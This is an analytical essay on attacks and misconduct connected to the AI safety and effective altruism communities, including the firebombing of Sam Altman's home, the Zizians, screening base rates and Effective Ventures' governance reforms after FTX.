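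A mentally ill person can still plan an attack. In a 2015 study of 119 terrorists who acted alone, Emily Corner and Paul Gill found signs of mental illness in about a third, compared with a few per cent of terrorists who belonged to groups. Those who were ill were just as likely as the others to prepare rationally. Weeks of preparation are therefore weak evidence against the defence's account, and an illness would not show that the defendant's beliefs were irrelevant. A psychotic person may take his fears from whatever he has been reading. Without AI he might have attacked someone else, harmed only himself, or got better.

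Isolation explains these cases less well. Moreno-Gama had a family, a church, a college and a job, and his mother moved to support him during the case. The prosecutor used this support against him, since it hadn't stopped him. The Zizians had one another, but they had cut themselves off from relatives and former friends who might have argued with them. Corner and Gill's finding suggests that mental illness is a poor general explanation for violence by people who act in groups, so the Zizians and Moreno-Gama probably need different explanations.

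The defence has an interest in stressing illness, and prosecutors have one in stressing ideology. AI safety organisations also have a reason to prefer the defence's account, because it blames one young man's illness rather than anything they published. Most people with psychosis never attack anyone, so illness cannot fully explain the violence any more than fear of AI can.

### Would a larger movement give anger somewhere to go?

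Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a structured alternative to attempted murder. Its main example is the climate movement, which told the public for decades that the stakes were existential but did not produce the wave of attacks on oil executives that one might expect. On this view, the AI safety field's reluctance to build a mass movement has made violence more likely.

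Both recent cases count against a simple version of this argument. Moreno-Gama had found an outlet. His lawyer says he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures, and PauseAI would have been glad to see him at a protest. Stop AI's co-founder had an organisation through which to express his anger. Outlets clearly do not work for everyone, but they may still reduce violence overall, since nobody can identify the people they calmed down.

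The wider environmental movement was also less peaceful than the comparison suggests. Radical environmentalists and animal rights activists committed more than a thousand crimes in the United States between 1970 and 2007, mostly attacks on property such as vandalism and arson. They killed very few people. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to bring down industrial society, was not close to any movement. He killed three people between 1985 and 1995.

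Climate campaigners also usually describe harm that builds up over decades. Some people in AI safety expect everyone to die within a few years, which gives them much less reason to be patient. And a frustrated climate activist can direct their anger at thousands of oil wells and power stations, whereas a handful of famous executives have come to represent the whole AI industry.

Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow studied Italian protest in the late 1960s and early 1970s and found that small-group violence grew as mass protest declined. Most people had left the movement, and some of those who remained turned to more extreme methods. If AI safety builds a mass movement that then fails, the most dangerous period could come afterwards. Organisers who promise a quick victory would increase that danger by setting up their most devoted supporters for disappointment.

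### How much can so few cases show?

Suppose we count the Zizians and the attack on Altman's home as two separate episodes. If such episodes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average number of episodes over the same number of years is about 0.2 to 7. The field could be much safer than its record suggests or several times more dangerous, so no comparison with another movement can be precise.

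It is also unclear how many people to count when calculating a rate of violence. Suppose a million people expect AI to kill everyone, and one of them commits an attack. A million average Americans commit roughly 40 to 50 killings a year, so one more would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary rate. But six deaths around the Zizians, a group of perhaps one or two dozen people, is an extremely high rate. It suggests that something about that group mattered much more than the ideas it shared with thousands of others.

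Reporters also look for connections after the event. Nobody would have counted Moreno-Gama's 34 messages if they had been about an unrelated subject. As more people discuss AI risk online, more of those who become violent for any reason will have discussed it too. That can't explain why someone would choose Altman's house, but it is a good reason not to treat every old post as a cause.

The alleged threats against OpenAI's staff and the firebombing came less than five months apart, after years in which nothing similar had happened to an AI company. Two incidents are too few to tell whether this is the start of a trend or just reflects how famous the companies and their leaders have become.

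### What the attacks have cost the field

The press quickly connected the attack on Altman's home to the field's ideas. Fortune ran an Associated Press story by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) under a headline that called Moreno-Gama an "AI doomer", a mocking term for people who think AI may destroy humanity. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* mentioned his activity on PauseAI's Discord, but reported that PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had condemned the attack. It added that nobody knew why he had moved from talk to violence.

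Coverage of the Zizians is often less careful. Andy Ngo traces the group to the rationalist and effective altruist communities and lists "AI doomerism" among its beliefs, along with veganism and anarchism. People rarely blame vegans for the Zizians, although veganism was at least as important to the group as AI. Most readers know a vegan but nobody who works on AI safety, so a story like this may be the first they hear of the field.

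The people who cheered the firebombing seem to have come mainly from outside the community. Transformer describes Instagram users, many posting under their full names, who joked about the attack or asked where to donate for bail. People who knew a lot about AI mostly condemned it. The same split appeared after the health insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed in December 2024, when some young people treated the accused man as a hero. The next attacker might therefore be someone who hates billionaires and has never read about AI risk.

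Fox LA reported that federal officials were treating the firebombing as domestic terrorism, though neither federal charge is a terrorism offence. The label can still affect sentencing. In 2007, a federal judge used a terrorism provision to lengthen the sentences of several environmental arsonists whose fires had killed nobody. Moreno-Gama's lawyer told reporters that prosecutors were turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder to please a billionaire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. The prosecution called such accusations offensive and untrue. A judge has ordered Moreno-Gama to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released.

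The violence could also harm peaceful campaigners. Police worried about another attack have a reason to read public chat servers and watch protests, which may keep away people with careers to protect. PauseAI would then be left with protesters who have less to lose, the opposite of what it needs.

The firebombing has caused little visible political damage. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, the strong poll results on human control of AI and Senator Ossoff's victory speech all came after it. The attack may still have done harm, because support might have grown faster without it. Altman wrote in his response that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked everyone to calm down their language and tactics. If someone had died at his house that morning, the public would probably have responded much more harshly to the field.

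## Can screening and other safeguards prevent such harm?

A programme trying to keep out another Bankman-Fried or another firebomber would have to find one dangerous applicant among many harmless ones. Suppose 5,000 people enter the field, five of them will eventually do serious harm, and a screening test catches 80% of the dangerous people but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
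|---|---|---|---|
| Will do serious harm | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Will not | about 250 | about 4,745 | 4,995 |

Fewer than 2% of the people flagged are dangerous. These numbers are invented, and they probably make the test look far more accurate than a real one would be. MATS's applications explain at most about a third of the variation in mentors' ratings a few months later, so they can't be expected to reveal who will commit a crime in nine years. A second, independent test of the same quality would cut the flagged group to about three dangerous people and 12 harmless ones, but together the tests would miss nearly two of the five dangerous people.

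Whether to exclude everyone flagged depends on how much harm that would prevent. If each harmless recruit would have done $1 million worth of good, turning away 250 of them loses $250 million worth, so the four harms would have to average more than $62.5 million each to justify it. Another FTX would easily exceed that. But rejecting someone from an online course doesn't stop them from opening a cryptocurrency exchange or committing arson. If exclusion prevents only one harm in ten, the same 250 harmless people are turned away, and the average harm would have to exceed $625 million.

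The same test is more useful later, when entrants are about to join boards or take control of large sums. Suppose 50 of them reach that point and one is dangerous. About a quarter of the people flagged would then be dangerous. A funder would not need to exclude any of those flagged, because it could ask for an audit or a second signature on large payments instead.

Screening at entry also misses people who change afterwards. Stop AI says its co-founder turned against non-violence after helping to start the non-violent group. Readers and people who post in public chat rooms, as Moreno-Gama did, aren't screened because they need nobody's approval. Donors don't apply for a place either, and the people who would have to question them are usually hoping for their money.

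### Checks on people with power

The best-documented reforms are those of Effective Ventures, two linked charities, one British and one American, that housed around a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Zach Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023, described the reforms in *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* (2024). The projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million, but in mid-2022 the charities had no chief executives and only one in-house lawyer.

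Board candidates now declare their conflicts of interest and list any controversies that might surface. The charities read candidates' social media, call former colleagues chosen by the charity as well as those chosen by the candidate, and let project heads object. These checks are reasonable for boards of three or four people but would be far too slow for 5,000 course applicants.

The rules on conflicts of interest used to be weak. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the regulator for England and Wales, found that two trustees' roles at FTX's foundation and its Future Fund made it unclear whom they were acting for. Trustees did not have to disclose conflicts on joining until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. But the regulator found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, or that anyone had mishandled a conflict over FTX's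 money. Better rules were sensible, but there is little sign that they would have changed what happened. Board members now have to disclose conflicts at every vote. Robinson worries slightly that they step aside too often, which matters when a board has only three members.

Staff also check the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. Robinson thinks these checks would probably have missed the fraud at FTX, because the database they use relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. Finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit.

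The charities are now more willing to refuse money because of doubts about a donor's character, and at least one project has decided not to approach someone as a result. This less formal change might have helped more, since the 2018 warnings about Bankman-Fried were about his character. But not asking for money is much easier than giving back millions, and by October 2024 the charities had not returned any donations over such concerns.

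Limiting dependence on a donor doesn't require judging the donor's character. In 2022 some of the projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid. The charities now require projects to keep reserves. One commenter on Robinson's essay pointed out that the cryptocurrency crash could have slashed FTX's giving even if the company had been honest, and worried about a similar dependence on Anthropic. Another replied that a charity that could lose half its income without serious disruption is probably hoarding money. Keeping enough cash to close a project in an orderly way seems a fair compromise.

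Robinson also thinks EA organisations should value professional experience more, especially in law and finance. A commenter who used to agree listed all the major problems at Effective Ventures that they knew of and checked whether outside experts had helped. To their dismay, insiders had done better about as often as the experts. Someone else noted that experts who arrive mid-crisis have to work with whatever the insiders built, so the list is weaker evidence about hiring experts early.

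### Who hears the complaints?

The Centre for Effective Altruism has a community health team that takes complaints about people in the movement. According to the Centre's *What does "community health" mean?*, when someone has caused harm, the team can talk to them about their behaviour, bar them from the Centre's events and warn other organisations. It can't expel anyone from the movement, which, as TIME put it, anybody can claim to belong to.

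A law firm independently reviewed how the team had handled complaints about the board member who resigned in 2023, and the boards published a summary, *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* (2024). Julia Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate, but some of the incidents happened after that. There were few checks on her decisions, and her manager had only some of the facts. The boards concluded that the team had made important but unintentional mistakes, and barred the former board member from the charities' activities for two years. He said the overall impression was broadly accurate and that he deeply regretted his actions.

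More than one member of the team now sees most cases. In a recent difficult case, two caseworkers wrote down their proposals separately before comparing them. The team is also building a system to flag when different caseworkers receive complaints about the same person. All of these changes would probably have helped in the earlier case, where one person knew far more than anyone else.

A newer case suggests that such reforms are of limited use when managers don't recognise harassment. *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, published in early 2026 by someone who had worked at the Centre, is a first-person account of harassment there, two independent legal reviews and a settlement. According to the account, an investigator found that managers had failed to recognise harassment or take reasonable steps to prevent it, but found no evidence that they had knowingly tolerated it. The British law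 that requires those steps took effect in October 2024, so at least some of the failure probably came after the new policies. One case can't show whether harassment has become rarer.

Effective Ventures also made it easier for staff to report wrongdoing. They can go to any of several contacts, including a man and a woman and people more and less involved in EA, or write to the boards anonymously. The charities don't promise absolute confidentiality, because an investigation may have to reveal who complained. Robinson had seen no staff abuse the system.

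These protections would have done little for the people who warned about Bankman-Fried in 2018, because they worked for his company, not the charity, and spoke up anyway. They needed someone with authority to record the warning, look into it and tell them the outcome.

### Codes against violence

Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups faced questions after the attack on Sam Altman's home. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the group's moderators thought one of Moreno-Gama's 34 messages was ambiguous and warned him, although none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events.

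The moderators seem to have had no better option before the attack. Reporting every ambiguous message to the police would have produced false alarms on the scale of the 250 in the table, and banning him sooner would have cut him off from people who were urging peaceful protest. Their one avoidable mistake came after the attack, when a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, and stopped only when others realised that investigators might need them. A rule to keep banned users' messages would take almost no effort.

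Stop AI's commitment to non-violence seems to have been more useful. When the group's co-founder allegedly renounced it, his colleagues had a clear breach to report. Such a commitment can make it easier for friends to decide that someone has gone too far, even though it can't stop him from becoming violent.

### Should linked organisations separate?

Because its projects were legally part of the same two charities, a lawsuit over one project's donor could have taken money from all of them. The boards decided in late 2023 to make the projects independent organisations, which they expected to take up to two years. Most of the projects wanted to leave anyway.

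Splitting projects into separate organisations is a good way to contain legal and financial damage, but it makes a dangerous person harder to deal with. Effective Ventures kept one list of people whose money it would not take. A dozen separate organisations will each need their own list, or a way to share one. The two-year ban on the former board member applied to each project only while it remained part of the charities.

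Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023), in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, wanted organisations to share more about how they manage risk, and wanted someone to have the capacity to investigate when "something shady might be happening". They interviewed about 20 people and found few reforms that were clearly good, because often some thoughtful people liked an idea and others thought it would do harm. The project took about two months of one person's time, which is very little for a movement that had just lost a major donor to fraud, though they never claimed that it was comprehensive.

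They also wanted a full investigation into the links between FTX and EA. Robinson opposed one because the earlier legal investigation and related work had cost more than $750,000 in fees, and he doubted that people with private information would cooperate if an investigator could publish it. He may be right that they wouldn't cooperate, but an investigator could still learn a lot by asking how organisations handled warnings and why their checks failed, without trying to establish who knew what.

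### Someone whose job is to manage risk

One community builder complained that the field was chasing numbers and hype while neglecting the skills it lacked and the harm it might do. Other community builders, including more senior ones, mostly dismissed these concerns. The writer thought this made the problem worse over time, because people who worried about the work left, more enthusiastic people replaced them, and there was plenty of money for community building but none for criticising it.

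This is one person's experience, and some of the dismissed concerns may have been wrong, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose three of a team's ten members are worried. If two of them leave and enthusiasts replace them, the worried share falls from 30% to 10% without anyone changing their mind.

The proposed remedy is to create jobs for people who focus on managing risk. Thinking about what could go wrong takes time from other work. That is a good reason for a student group with three organisers not to create such a job, but a weak one for a funder or a programme that handles thousands of applicants. Robinson says that many of his charities' reforms would have been cheaper and less stressful before the crisis, since lawyers charge more for work at short notice.

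The risk manager should report to the board, because the head of a programme will rarely welcome advice to slow it down. She should be able to delay a large grant or a public endorsement for, say, two weeks while she asks questions. Even without suspecting fraud, she might have asked in 2022 why projects were spending money they had not received.

### The price of caution

All these safeguards can exclude people who are merely odd. Habryka regretted keeping awkward people out of the Lightcone offices, and people with unusual manners or unpopular opinions will often seem vaguely "off" to others. Excluding someone can also harm people they would have helped, even when the complaint is well founded. One commenter on the boards' summary said that the former board member's advice had helped them get out of a manipulative situation, so excluding him earlier would have left them more vulnerable.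 Another answered that praising him there would discourage women from coming forward. Both could be right, which is a reason to match the penalty to the conduct and not to decide it in a comment thread.

Secrecy is harder to avoid. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), the team tries not to use information in ways the person who gave it would not want, except for legal reasons or in cases of serious danger. This protects people who complain, but it can leave an employer unaware of complaints that the team has known about for years.

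After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures also restricted what its staff and board members could say in public, on its lawyers' advice. Robinson thinks the restrictions seriously damaged the community's understanding of what had happened and reduced trust in its leaders. He still isn't sure they were a mistake, because careless statements could have led to undeserved lawsuits.

Warnings about individuals carry a legal risk too. In England, someone who tells another organisation that a man harasses women may have to prove it, or show that they had a proper reason to pass it on and did so without malice. Careful people therefore tend to give vague warnings, such as "I'd be cautious about him". The man can't respond to a warning that vague, and the listener can't tell whether he was rude at a dinner or assaulted someone.

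The people who weigh these complaints gain a good deal of power. In a comment on *Closing notes on Nonlinear investigation*, a manager on the community health team agreed that the team was not "the EA police", but said that it used its information to advise on decisions as part of its daily work. The team doesn't rule out acting against someone who comes to it, since in many disputes each side has complaints about the other. That is fair, but an abrasive person might reasonably hesitate to report a popular colleague.

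Overlapping roles add to the worry. A commenter on *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* objected that Wise was central both to the reform project and to the community health team, whose work might itself need reform. The team has sometimes had one person remove the names from a case and another decide it, which should reduce favouritism, but a famous donor or a board member will be recognisable from the facts alone. For complaints about its own leaders, the team planned to ask someone outside Effective Ventures for an independent view, though it wasn't sure a suitable person would always be willing.
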